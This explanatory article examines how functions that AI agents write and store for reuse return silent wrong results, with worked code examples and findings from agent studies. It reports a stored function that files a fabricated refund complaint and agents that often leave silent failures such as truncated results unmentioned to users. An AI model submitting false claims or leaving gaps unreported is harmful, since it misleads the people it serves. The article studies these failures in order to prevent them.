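# Silent wrong results from stored functions that AI agents wrote and reuse

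## How agents store functions, and what a silent wrong result is

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and lets the model write and run code, read files or web pages, and use the results to choose its next step. Many tasks resemble earlier ones, and writing the same code again costs money, so some agents save small functions for reuse. A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns an output. A *stored function* is one that an agent wrote during one task and saved for later tasks. Researchers also call it a tool or a skill. The agent's *library* is the collection of stored functions it picks from.

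*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 126 tasks with recurring steps, once with a library and once without. With a library, GPT-5.2 used 79% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for) on the tasks it solved both times, and its success rate rose from 87% to 90%.

A stored function that worked once can later return an incorrect value in the expected form, with no error or warning. This is a *silent wrong result*. It looks like a correct answer, so neither the agent nor the person who asked has an obvious reason to check it.

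### The store-and-reuse cycle

Most systems follow the same cycle. The agent solves a task with code and turns the useful part into a function with named inputs. If the function passes a test or review, called the *admission check*, the system saves it in a library with a short description in plain language. When a later task arrives, the system compares it with the saved descriptions and picks the functions that seem to fit. The agent then calls one of them with new inputs.

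Two papers from May 2023 set the pattern for how agents store functions. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. GPT-4 writes a short program for a task, such as crafting a stone shovel. The system runs the program and sends GPT-4 the results from the game and any error from the interpreter, the software that executes the code. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the agent's current state, including its inventory and position, and decides whether the program achieved the task. If it did, the system adds the program to its library. If not, GPT-4 revises the program, and after four rounds without success the agent moves on to another task.

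Voyager therefore stores a function once one model, the critic, judges that a single run succeeded. When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. But the critic makes mistakes, and in one case it did not recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

To store a program, the system has GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, write a description of it. The system converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and files the program under that embedding in a library. When the agent gets a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a suggestion for solving it, and the system retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest to that suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. The library also helped in a new world, where the agent started with an empty inventory and succeeded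 in all three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. Crafting a diamond pickaxe took 19 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it took 36, and one of the three attempts failed.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to logic puzzles and to office tasks such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone. A strong model writes a Python function from three solved examples, then turns three more examples into tests and runs the function on them. If a test fails, the model can correct how the test calls the function but not the function itself, and if the failures continue, the system gives up on that function. A function that passes goes to a cheaper model with sample calls that show how to turn a question into inputs. Another model, the dispatcher, matches incoming tasks to existing functions. It chose correctly about 95% of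 the time in a trial with six kinds of task.

A test of only three extra examples still stopped some bad functions. For three of the six kinds of task, GPT-3.5 Turbo never wrote a function that passed. Cai and colleagues attribute its failures on the hard puzzles mainly to functions that were too narrow and might work only on the examples the model had started from. With functions that GPT-4 wrote, the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo became far more accurate, going from 18.9% to 100% correct on the meeting problems.

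*Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which works on scientific calculations. The method is called test-time tool evolution because the library can start empty and grow while the agent answers questions. A model first splits a question into calculation steps. For each step, the system looks for a stored function with a similar description and reuses it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the model writes a new function, which must pass a syntax check, a trial execution and a check against the rules of the scientific field. The system then splits the function into its smallest reusable parts, discards near-duplicates of existing functions, and adds the rest to the library. Once the library exceeds its limit (500 functions in the experiments), the system deletes the functions that the agent rarely uses.

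The prompt for writing a function asks for a description of inputs and outputs with units, and for a small test example. It also tells the model to "simulate" running the function on that example, which means predicting the output. Trial execution is a separate step in the design, so the prompt alone does not show how much each function is actually run. For the library they published with their benchmark, Lu and colleagues added a stricter rule and kept only functions that had contributed to a correct final answer. The agent reused 41% of its functions at least ten times on that benchmark, so a fault in one of those functions could have caused many errors.

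Some systems start from code that people have already written. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, which turns a research paper's published code into a function that an agent can call. ToolMaker installs the code, writes a Python function around it and runs the function on one example input. A model then judges whether the result is plausible and whether the program printed any signs of trouble. The model has no correct answer to compare the result with. If the model finds a problem, ToolMaker diagnoses it and rewrites the function.

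SkillCraft reduces the cycle to four operations: save a function, get it, execute it, and list what the library holds. Its admission check rejects code with syntax errors. It also flags a silent failure and rejects the function if more than half of the returned fields contain "Unknown", "None" or 0. This catches results that are mostly blank, but a complete set of believable wrong numbers would pass.

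### Executable functions and written instructions

The word "skill" covers more than code. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 65 papers, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that carries out the task, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface that lists its name, inputs and return type. The policy can be executable code, plain-language instructions, a trained controller, or a mixture. Of the 19 systems in the survey's overview table, six, including Voyager, use only code, and four use only written text.

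Whether a skill is stored as written instructions or as code affects how errors arise. A model rereads written instructions each time and may adapt them to a changed situation or misread them. An interpreter executes stored code exactly as written. Evidence about one kind of skill therefore does not carry over to the other without further testing, and a study that reports on "skills" is hard to use unless readers know which kind it tested.

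### Crashes, explicit errors and silent wrong results

One simple example is a function that Lu and colleagues print in full. It computes the molar volume of a gas, the space that one mole (a fixed number of molecules) takes up, as V = RT/P, where R is a constant, about 8.314, T is the temperature in kelvin and P is the pressure in pascals. The function then multiplies the result by 1,000 to convert it to litres. The agent wrote it for a gas at 330 kelvin and 20,000 pascals. The table gives the results of that call and three others, worked out by hand from the printed code.

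| Pressure entered | Temperature entered | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (pascals) | 330 (kelvin) | Returns 137.2 | Correct |
| 0 | 330 (kelvin) | Stops with a division-by-zero error | Loud failure |
| 20 (kilopascals) | 330 (kelvin) | Returns about 137,200 | Silent wrong result, absurdly large |
| 20,000 (pascals) | 56.85 (the same temperature in Celsius) | Returns 23.6 | Silent wrong result, believable |

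The Celsius call is the dangerous one because its wrong result looks plausible. A mole of gas at room temperature and normal pressure fills about 24 litres, so few chemists would find 23.6 odd. The original task then multiplied the molar volume by the gas's density, 1.23 grams per litre, to get its molar mass. The correct volume gives the reference answer of 169 grams per mole, while the wrong one gives 29, which is also the molar mass of air.

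The division by zero produces an *exception*, a signal that the program could not carry out an operation. If no code catches the exception, the program stops, which is called a crash. Code can also catch an exception and continue without reporting it (a *swallowed exception*), often after substituting a *fallback value*, such as zero or an empty list, for the real value.

Voyager gives examples of both an exception and a milder error. When GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, the crafting function raised an exception with the message that no such item existed, and GPT-4 rewrote the program to craft a wooden axe. In another case, the program reported that it could not make sticks because it needed two more planks. An explicit error message like this names the cause and need not stop the program. Crashes and explicit errors are both *loud failures*, meaning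 that the agent can see that something went wrong and react. In the Celsius case, the agent has nothing to react to because every operation in the function succeeded.

A *contract* states what a function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its output. The molar-volume function's documentation text contains one, which says that the function takes pascals and kelvin and returns litres per mole. Python does not enforce that text, so the contract protects only a caller who reads and follows it. A line of code that rejected temperatures below, say, 150 would have turned the 23.6 into an explicit error, but it would also have rejected legitimate questions about very cold gases.

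### Correct only in a context

The same code produced both 137.2 and 23.6, but in different *contexts*. A function's context is everything it depends on besides its code: the inputs, files, units, software versions, machine settings and the question asked. A function is correct only relative to a context. The admission check tests the function in one or a few contexts, and the library then stores the code, usually with little of that context.

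A library entry in Voyager contains the program and the embedding of its description, but not the inventory and surroundings in which the critic approved the program. Cai and colleagues also keep sample calls, so later callers can see what the inputs should look like. Lu and colleagues ask for units and a test example. ToolMaker preserves the most about the machine. It saves a snapshot of the whole installed system with Docker, which packages software with everything it needs to run, so the function runs with the same software versions on any computer.

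Even an exact copy of the machine doesn't guarantee that a function will work on new inputs. Wölflein and colleagues had ToolMaker write functions for 15 research tasks, then tested them on inputs it had not seen. Twelve functions passed every test. One of the others, a function that predicts which parts of a protein touch each other, handled two of three new calls correctly. It failed on the third, where the protein sequence contained a placeholder for an unknown element. The example input had no placeholder, and when the researchers added one and ran ToolMaker again, the new function passed every test. The earlier function worked on sequences without placeholders, the only kind ToolMaker had seen, but the snapshot didn't record that limit.

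Retrieval does little to close the gap. Lu and colleagues' system compares the description of a step with the descriptions of stored functions, but two functions with almost the same description can need different units. Lu and colleagues warn that in a large library, near-identical calculators with slightly different input assumptions can crowd out the right one. Jiang and colleagues' scheme includes a condition for when a skill applies, which would be the natural place to record the context, but they note that implementations often reduce this condition to a score and a threshold.

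A correct function can also return a wrong answer if the model passes it the wrong input. Cai and colleagues used a task in which the model must supply the brackets that complete an unfinished sequence. GPT-4 sometimes closed brackets itself before calling the stored function, so the function worked on a different sequence and returned an incorrect output. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on this task, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 92.2% with the same function.

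A worked example in the paper by Lu and colleagues may be a silent wrong result that went unnoticed. The problem is to find how much silver a current of 8.46 amperes deposits on a tray in 8.0 hours. The agent reused a stored function for electric charge, which returned 30,500 coulombs. Charge is current multiplied by time in seconds, which gives about 243,600 coulombs for the printed figures, eight times as much. The agent used the smaller number in later steps and got 31.6 grams of silver, but eight hours of current would deposit about 272 grams. The paper counts 31.6 grams as correct because its reference answer is 33.98 grams, which also fits a single hour of current. It counts a rival answer of 285.6 grams as wrong and attributes it to a likely mistake with the time units, although that answer is much closer to the eight-hour figure.

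The printed trace omits the time the agent passed to the function, so the error could be in the function, the call, or the printed duration. If the duration was printed correctly, the wrong charge passed through every later step, and the comparison with the reference answer then confirmed it.

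## Finding the assumptions a function carries from its first task

An agent writes a function for one task, and the code can come to rely on anything that was true of that task without anyone noting it. A person or a model can find many of these assumptions by reading the code before it enters the library. For each line, the reader asks what must be true for it to give the right answer, and what would happen if that were false. The reader is looking for assumptions that, when false, would lead to a wrong result without raising an error.

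The assumptions a function carries from its first task fall roughly into five kinds: hardcoded paths and constants, unstated assumptions about the input, behaviour that depends on the machine, state left over from earlier runs, and a name or description that overstates what the code does.

### A worked example: April sales

Suppose an agent has to total the April sales in a CSV file. It writes this Python function, and the library stores it.

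```python
import csv
from datetime import datetime

def total_april_sales(path):
    """Return total sales for April."""
    total = 0
    with open(path) as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            date = datetime.strptime(row["date"], "%m/%d/%Y")
            if date.month == 4:
                total += int(row["amount"])
    return total
```

The function reads the text date in each row as month, day, year (`"%m/%d/%Y"`) and adds up the amounts for April. The first file came from an American shop and had three rows: 150 on 04/03/2026, 100 on 04/18/2026 and 90 on 05/02/2026. The function correctly returned 250.

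Later the agent gets a file from a British shop, which puts the day first.

| Date in the new file | Amount | What the shop meant | How the function reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2026 | 100 | 3 April | 4 March |
| 05/04/2026 | 200 | 5 April | 4 May |
| 04/05/2026 | 400 | 4 May | 5 April |

The function returns 400 instead of the correct April total of 300 because it skips both April sales and counts the one from May. Python's date parser, `strptime`, raises an exception only when the text cannot be a date in the given format, and all three dates are valid whether the day or the month comes first.

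A longer file would probably have exposed the mistake. The parser would fail on 18/04/2026, because there is no eighteenth month. Only 144 of the 365 days in an ordinary year, about 39%, have a day number of 12 or less. If sales fell on random days of the year, a three-row file would parse without an error about 6% of the time, and a ten-row file about once in 11,000. But dates in real files are not random, and a report on the first twelve days of a month would never cause an error, however many rows it had. A longer file also wouldn't cause an error if the function skips rows it cannot parse (a swallowed exception).

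The agent can't tell from the new file which date order is right, because no date in it has a number above 12 in the first or second position. It has to get the order from elsewhere, for example from the person who asked or from the settings of the program that exported the file.

The rest of the function deserves the same reading.

| Code | Gives the right answer only if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
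| `row["date"]`, `row["amount"]` | the columns have exactly these names | Stops with an error |
| `int(row["amount"])` | every amount is a whole number | Stops at "12.50" |
| `"%m/%d/%Y"` | the month comes first | Wrong total, or an error if a day is above 12 |
| `date.month == 4` | the file covers a single year | Adds April 2025 to April 2026 |
| `total += ...` | all amounts are in one currency and each sale appears once | Wrong total |

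The first two assumptions can stay because Python enforces them. The others need work, and the next version deals with most of them.

```python
def total_sales_for_month(path, year, month, date_format):
    """Sum the amount column for one month of one year.

    date_format: order of the date parts, such as "%d/%m/%Y".
    Each sale must appear once, and all amounts in one currency.
    """
    total = 0
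    with open(path) as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            date = datetime.strptime(row["date"], date_format)
            if date.year == year and date.month == month:
                total += int(row["amount"])
    return total
```

This function returns 300 for the British file when called with the year 2026, the month 4 and the format `"%d/%m/%Y"`. A caller who passes the American format still gets 400. However, the date order now appears in the call, where the agent or a reviewer can compare it with what they know about the file. Giving `date_format` a default value would undo most of this improvement, because a caller who left out the argument would get the first shop's format again. The conditions about currency and duplicates are still only text.

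### Hardcoded paths and constants

A hardcoded value is one that the code fixes although it ought to vary from task to task.

```python
def price_with_tax(net):
    return round(net * 1.19, 2)
```

This function is right for a German invoice, where the standard rate of value-added tax is 19%. For a French invoice of 100 euros it returns 119, but the French rate is 20%, so the correct price is 120. To find values like this rate, a reader can check whether each number and piece of quoted text in the function would be the same in the next task. The number of litres in a cubic metre would be the same, but a tax rate, a folder name or a customer's complaint might change.

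*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) examines agents that write Python functions while they use websites. It reports that the library for a shopping site contained `fill_refund_request_form`, a function that always enters the complaint "It broke after just three days of use", whatever the actual reason for the refund. An agent using it for a customer who received the wrong size would send the shop a false claim, and the form would probably accept it. A check on the function's return value could also miss the error, because the complaint is sent to the shop and not returned to the agent.

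The same library method produces a constant that is harder to spot. Its functions often refer to the buttons and fields on a page by ID numbers, which the browser software assigns as it runs. After the function's first click, the page may reload or update, and the next ID may then belong to a different element or to none. Hajimiri and colleagues say the function may then fail silently, raise an error, or act on the wrong element. The code alone doesn't show whether an ID is short-lived or permanent, so a reader has to know where the number came from. An agent without stored functions avoids the problem because it looks at the page before every action. A function could do the same, but it loses most of the benefit of reuse if each look requires a call to a model.

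Hardcoded paths work in much the same way. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, describe one in a code repair by GPT-5. The code belonged to pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely mistakes, and the task (issue 4661) was to make pylint keep its own files where an accepted standard for desktop systems says they should go. GPT-5 checked one environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to programs. If the variable was missing, the patch in most cases fell back on a fixed path:

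```python
PYLINT_HOME = os.path.join(USER_HOME, ".local", "share", "pylint")
```

That is the Linux convention. The human developers instead called a small library that looks up the right folder for each operating system:

```python
PYLINT_HOME = appdirs.user_cache_dir("pylint")
```

Python can also build GPT-5's path on Windows or a Mac, so that line would not raise an error there, but the files would end up where other programs and users do not expect them. Even on Linux, the two patches would use different folders. GPT-5's patch uses the one for permanent data, while the developers' patch uses the one for cached files, which a program can recreate.

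This was a patch to an existing program, not a stored function, but the same habit could affect stored functions. Its frequency is hard to judge. Of 900 repair attempts by three models, 243 failed, and Jiang, Huang and colleagues attributed nine of the failures to hardcoding and similar bad practices, three for each model. They analysed only attempts that failed the benchmark's tests, so their count would miss hardcoded values that passed because they happened to suit the test machine, which are the ones that cause trouble later in a library.

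### Unstated assumptions about the input

The date order in the April example and the use of pascals and kelvin in the gas function are both assumptions about the input. Most of the other assumptions are just as short, and each line of code in the next table would look fine in a review.

| Assumption | Code | New input | Returns | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units: weight is in kilograms | `weight * 2.5` (shipping at 2.50 per kilogram) | 10 pounds | 25.00 | 11.34 |
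| Sorting: the newest price comes last | `prices[-1]` (the last item) | 12, 11, 10, newest first | 10 | 12 |
| Missing values: every number is a reading | `sum(v) / len(v)` (the average) | 20, 22, 0, 21, where 0 marks a failed sensor | 15.75 | 21 |
| Column meaning: the third column is the amount paid | `sum(float(r[2]) for r in rows)` | A new export with list prices (50 and 180) in third place, before the amounts paid (40 and 150) | 230 | 190 |

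The April function reads columns by name, which guards against the last of these mistakes as long as the names keep their meaning. Reading by name doesn't help if the shop starts including tax in the figures under "amount".

Rules of the form "everything except" are worth checking, because they apply to types of input that the author never thought about. Jiang, Huang and colleagues give an example from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, which was wrongly converting certain low-precision decimal numbers to a higher precision. Claude's patch converted every array to decimals unless it already held decimal or complex numbers. That fixed the reported problem, but it also turned arrays of true/false values into numbers. The developers' patch converted only integers. An existing test caught the mistake in Claude's patch, but a newly stored function has no older tests to catch one, and an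 array of ones and zeros in place of true and false will pass through many later calculations without an error.

A reader can tell from the code alone that `prices[-1]` takes the last item, but not whether the next supplier will sort its file the same way. For each input, the reader therefore has to write down what the first task supplied, including properties that nobody asked for, such as the order of the rows or the absence of gaps. The original file is the best evidence of these properties, so it helps if the library keeps a copy or at least a few rows.

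### Machine behaviour

A function can depend on the computer that runs it in ways that are barely visible in the code, or not visible at all. The best-documented case involves chemistry scripts that people wrote.

Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Leptazolines A–D*, used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to determine the three-dimensional structure of compounds from a cyanobacterium. NMR measures how the atoms in a molecule respond to a strong magnetic field, and the position of each atom's signal is called its chemical shift. Chemists calculate the shifts for each candidate structure and see which candidate fits the measurement. The team processed these calculations with a published set of Python programs, the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, and found that the calculated shifts depended on the operating system. They called this a previously unrecognised flaw that "could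 lead to incorrect conclusions".

A flexible molecule switches between several shapes, called conformers. Each has its own energy and its own set of shifts, and the lower its energy, the more often the molecule takes that shape. The script therefore needs the energies to work out how much weight each conformer's shifts should get in the average. The energies and the shifts come from two types of output file. According to ChemistryViews, the scripts relied on the operating system to list both types in the same order so that the right files ended up together. Stripped down to a few lines with invented file names, the pattern looks like this:

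```python
energy_files = glob.glob("*_energy.txt")
shift_files = glob.glob("*_shift.txt")
pairs = zip(energy_files, shift_files)
```

The `glob` function lists the files whose names match a pattern, in whatever order the system supplies them, and `zip` pairs items from separate lists by position. Suppose a molecule spends 90% of its time in shape A, with a chemical shift of 20 ppm, and 10% in shape B, with a shift of 30 ppm. The correct average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 ppm. If the system lists one group of files in reverse, the script computes 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 ppm, which is also a plausible chemical shift.

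The team tried Windows 10, Ubuntu 16 (a version of Linux) and two versions of macOS. The results were wrong on Ubuntu and one of the macOS versions, ChemistryViews reports. The error in the team's own case was under 1 ppm, according to Chemistry World, but could be larger for other molecules. Even a small error can matter here, because each compound had eight possible arrangements that are hard to tell apart by NMR.

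The scripts had been public since 2014. Chemistry World reports more than 150 citations and adds that not every citing study is likely to have used the code, so 150 is a rough upper limit on the number of papers at risk and doesn't show how many were wrong. The papers are hard to check because authors seldom state which operating system they used. The team's small fix sorts the files and warns the user of possible problems. In a copy of the corrected script, *nmr-data_compilation.py* (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019), the header describes the change as "Fix the output sorting issue". Sorting is enough if both groups contain the same conformers under matching names. If one file is missing, every pair after the gap is wrong, so it is safer to match the files by conformer name and stop if a partner is missing.

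File order is one of several settings that a function can pick up from its machine:

- **Time zone.** `datetime.fromtimestamp(1775001600).month` converts a count of seconds since 1970 into a local date and returns the month. It returns 4 on a computer set to London time and 3 on one set to New York time, where it is still the evening of 31 March. A function that totals April sales would count the sale on one machine and skip it on the other.
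- **Locale.** This is the setting for a country's conventions. After a program has loaded the user's locale, `locale.atof("1.234")` returns 1.234 under American settings and 1234.0 under German ones, because Germans write a point between the thousands.
- **Library or language version.** `round(2.5)` gives 3 in Python 2, which some old research code still needs, and 2 in Python 3, which rounds halves to the nearest even number.
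- **Working directory.** `open("prices.csv")` opens the file of that name in the folder where the program is running. If that folder holds last year's price list, the function returns last year's prices. If there is no such file, the program stops with an error.

A snapshot of the installed system, such as ToolMaker's, fixes the software versions and can fix the locale and time zone. But if the function reads files from a folder on the host computer, their order can still differ between hosts. The fixed time zone also may not be the one the question is about.

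### Leftover state

A function may find something that an earlier run left on the computer, such as an old output file, and treat it as new.

```python
def run_simulation(input_file):
    subprocess.run(["simulate", input_file, "-o", "result.txt"])
    with open("result.txt") as f:
        return float(f.read())
```

This function starts another program, `simulate`, which writes its answer to `result.txt`. The first run works and the function returns 12.4. On the second run, `simulate` cannot handle the new input and stops without writing anything. By default, Python's `subprocess.run` does not raise an exception when this happens. The old `result.txt` is still there, so the function reads it and returns 12.4 for an input that has no result. In an empty folder, the same failure would have caused an error at the `open` line. The function is therefore safest on its first run, when there is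 no old result to return, and the admission check is likely to test only that run.

Adding `check=True` to the call makes Python raise an exception when the other program reports failure, but it doesn't help when the program reports success without doing its job. Jiang, Huang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 found the right fix for a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and tried to apply it with the text-editing command `sed`. The search pattern didn't match the text, so `sed` left the file unchanged and reported success. The next test ran on the old code and failed as before. GPT-5 took this as evidence against its fix and switched to a worse one. Only four of the 243 failures involved this kind of tool problem, but the example shows why a function should delete the old output before calling the program and then confirm that a new file exists.

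State can also sit in memory. The next function is meant to count each order once, even if it appears twice in a list.

```python
def total_unique_orders(orders, seen=set()):
    total = 0
    for order_id, amount in orders:
        if order_id not in seen:
            seen.add(order_id)
            total += amount
    return total
```

Python creates the default set `seen` only once, when it defines the function, and keeps it between calls. If the first call gets order 1 for 50 and order 2 for 70, it correctly returns 120. Suppose the second call gets a list from another shop, with its own order 1 for 30 and an order 3 for 20. It returns 20 instead of 50, because number 1 is still in the set. Someone who tries to reproduce the error by running only the second call in a fresh session will get the correct answer, 50.

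To find leftover state, a reader can list everything the function reads that was not passed to it: files, databases, saved settings, variables outside the function, and default values that the code modifies. The reader can then check whether the current call created each item.

### Names and descriptions that promise too much

Sometimes the code does exactly what its author intended, and the label is what misleads later callers.

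```python
def count_customers(orders):
    """Return the number of customers."""
    return len(orders)
```

In the first task, every customer had placed one order, so the number of orders equaled the number of customers. For a later file with orders from Ana, Ben and Ana again, the function returns 3, but the correct answer is 2. The same code would be correct if the function were called `count_orders`.

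The label matters because an agent often chooses by the label alone. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) studied agents that see only each skill's name and description until they open it. One task was to count the coins in a video of a Mario game. The benchmark supplied three suitable skills, for processing video, editing images and counting objects. The library also held `video-frame-extraction`, a skill supplied for other tasks, including counting pedestrians. Its description looked like a better match for the request, and the agent invoked it in all 26 runs, although extracting frames is at most the first step in counting coins.

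These skills were text instructions written for the benchmark, not code written by an agent, so the case shows how a misleading match can lead an agent to pick the wrong skill, but not what a wrong function would return. The numbers also need some caution, because an appendix table gives 51 runs for the same mismatch and a total of 109 for the five mismatches it lists, out of 494 runs with the largest library. Elsewhere, Song and Wei report that only 8.9% of those runs, about 44, used any unsuitable skill.

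The overall results suggest that agents picked a wrong skill less often than they used none. When the library contained only helpful skills, the agents used them in 88% of runs and used no skill in the other 12%. With 202 skills, they used only helpful ones in about 53% of runs and none in 38.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped using skills, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept using them and included an unsuitable one in 14% of its runs. Sonnet's behaviour is more worrying for silent errors, because an agent that finds no stored function can still write new code.

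Song and Wei argue that wrongly calling a coded tool is more likely to cause a visible error than wrongly using a text skill, because code expects inputs of a certain type and form. That is true when the inputs are distinctive, so a function that needs a protein sequence will probably fail on a sales table. But `count_customers` returns the length of any list, and many small functions need only a number, a list or a file path. When inputs are this general, avoiding a wrong call depends more on the function's description.

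A useful test is to hide the function's name and description, write a new description from the code alone, and compare the two. For `count_customers`, the new description would be "returns the number of items in a list", which doesn't match the name. The description in the library should be just as literal and should also state the most similar task the function does not do: "Counts orders. Does not merge repeat orders by the same customer."

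### A checklist for parameters, recorded conditions and checks

A reader who finds an assumption can deal with it in three ways. The first is to turn it into a parameter that the caller must supply. This suits things that vary from task to task and that the caller can know, such as a date format. The second is to record it in the function's library entry, as part of the context in which the function worked. This suits things that rarely change or that the caller cannot choose, such as a package version. The third is to add a check, a line of code that stops with a clear error when the assumption is false.

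A check is the best choice wherever the code can test the assumption, because it works even if nobody reads the documentation. Code can test whether a list is in order, but not whether 03/04 means March or April. Parameters also add risk, because each one is another value the model can get wrong, as GPT-4 did when it altered the bracket sequences before calling a correct function. Constants that will never change should therefore stay in the code, and the caller should supply only what differs between tasks.

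| Assumption to look for | Turn it into | How |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate, message text, file path | Parameter | No default value, so that the caller has to choose |
| ID of a button or field | Check | Find the element by its label on every call, and stop unless exactly one matches |
| Units | Parameter | Put the unit in the name, such as `weight_kg` |
| Date order | Parameter | Require a format; stop if a date does not fit |
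| Column meaning | Check and recorded condition | Read columns by name and stop if one is missing; note what each contains |
| Row order | Check | Sort inside the function, or stop if the rows are out of order |
| Missing values | Parameter | Ask which marker means "missing", and count how many rows have it |
| File order | Check | Match files by name, and stop if one has no partner |
| Time zone and locale | Parameter | Pass both explicitly and ignore the machine's settings |
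| Library version and operating system | Recorded condition | Save them with the function and compare them at each call |
| Working directory | Parameter | Require the full path of every file |
| Old output file | Check | Delete it before the run, then confirm that a new one exists |
| Data kept in memory between calls | Check | Start each call with an empty collection, and test that two identical calls agree |
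| Name and description | Recorded condition | Describe what the code does, and name one similar task that it does not cover |

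## Making errors visible instead of replacing them with a value

A check that stops with a clear error helps only if the error reaches someone who can act on it. Often it doesn't, because other code catches the exception and continues with a fallback value.

Suppose the British sales file from the April example gains a fourth row, 14/04/2026 for 300, which brings the true April total to 600. The original function reads dates as month first, so it stops at the new row. Python's error message, `time data '14/04/2026' does not match format '%m/%d/%Y'`, is enough to work out what went wrong.

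An agent could also get rid of the error by skipping every date that the function cannot read:

```python
for row in csv.DictReader(f):
    try:
        date = datetime.strptime(row["date"], "%m/%d/%Y")
    except ValueError:
        continue
    if date.month == 4:
        total += int(row["amount"])
```

The function now returns 400, all of it from the sale on 4 May. It skips only the row that showed the date order was wrong.

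In pandas, a Python library for working with tables, a single argument can cause the same mistake. `pd.to_datetime(df["date"], format="%m/%d/%Y", errors="coerce")` turns every unreadable date into a missing value. A missing date never counts as April, so the total is again 400. The matching option for numbers turns the text "1,200" into a missing value, which pandas leaves out of a sum, so a column that contains 100 and "1,200" adds up to 100.

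### Zero, an empty list or an old value

Many functions catch every possible error in one place and return a fallback value.

```python
def stock_level(product):
    try:
        return warehouse.lookup(product)["quantity"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

`except Exception` catches almost any error, including mistakes in the function's own code. This function returns 0 when the warehouse has run out of a product, but also when the network is down or the warehouse has renamed the "quantity" field. An agent that reorders whatever is out of stock would order products that the warehouse already has.

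An empty list is just as ambiguous. If a function that looks for unpaid invoices returns one, either everybody has paid or the search failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a real case in which a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a Mac failed to back up to an external drive for 60 days. Wu tested six explanations and ruled out each one, partly because the diagnostic programs were misleading. The operating system denied these programs access, so they returned nothing, which was recorded as "normal/empty". The same access restriction had caused the backups to fail. The diagnostic programs now record error messages separately and label denied requests as denied.

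An old value is harder to spot than a zero because it was once correct.

```python
def euros_per_dollar():
    try:
        rate = download_rate()
        save_to_cache(rate)
        return rate
    except Exception:
        return read_from_cache()
```

Suppose the last successful download gave a rate of 0.92, and the rate has since fallen to 0.85. If the download fails today, the function converts a 1,000-dollar invoice to 920 euros instead of 850. It will keep using the old rate until the download works again. If the function also returned the rate's date, the caller could decide whether the rate is recent enough.

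A cache can even store the error itself. In Wu's system, a nightly job collected material from about 290 notes and had a language model look for connections. A malformed character in one note made a request fail. The logging code wrote the error message to the same output stream as the data, so the job cached the message as if it were material from the notes. The model then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine report. The most important part of the fix was to send log messages to the separate stream that operating systems provide for errors.

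### Partial answers that look complete

A function can also succeed at every step and still return only part of what the caller asked for. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs that agents can call. Code called a wrapper connects the agent to each database's API, the interface that takes requests from other programs. Not all of the wrappers were written by agents, so the results apply only indirectly to functions that agents write and store.

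A language model compared documentation, interfaces and wrappers to find suspected failures, and an agent then ran queries designed to trigger them. Two of the researchers checked the results by hand for 15 databases and programs and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper.

The EMDB database holds more than 61,000 three-dimensional structures from electron microscopes, but a search returns at most 1,000 rows. An agent that doesn't know about the limit may present those 1,000 as the full set. When a study on ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies, has no posted results, the website states this clearly, but the wrapper reports success and returns an empty list of outcomes. In another test, the agent had to find studies marked as violating a US reporting law. It searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" and got an empty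 response because the register's search term is only "FDAAA 801". That response could easily be mistaken for a finding that no study had broken the law.

The test cases came from suspected failures, so 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading the proportions as typical. Some of the 91 are features that a website offers but its API lacks. The most common issue was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences, while only four involved error handling or a false report of success. The audit is therefore better evidence of partial answers than of swallowed exceptions.

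Singh and colleagues also noticed that the agent generally told the user about loud failures, such as an unavailable API, but often didn't mention silent ones, such as a possibly shortened list. They don't give a count. A function can make the limit visible by comparing the number of rows it received with the total the database reports. If the database gives no total, a result of exactly 1,000 rows is reason enough to flag the answer as possibly incomplete.

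### How an error loses its cause

An error often passes through several layers of code before anyone sees it, and each layer may shorten the message. In Wu's system, a daily summary failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means that one server got a bad response from another. The system had switched to a backup model provider, and the day's earlier jobs had used up that provider's free quota.

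| Layer | What it passed on |
|---|---|
| Backup provider | A response that contained the real cause |
| Adapter, which translates between providers | A 502 error with that response inside |
| Proxy, which relays requests | The short error text only |
| Program that writes the summary | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

Wu calls each step reasonable on its own, but the final message contained nothing a person could act on. An agent that receives it may retry or wait, but neither will help until the quota renews.

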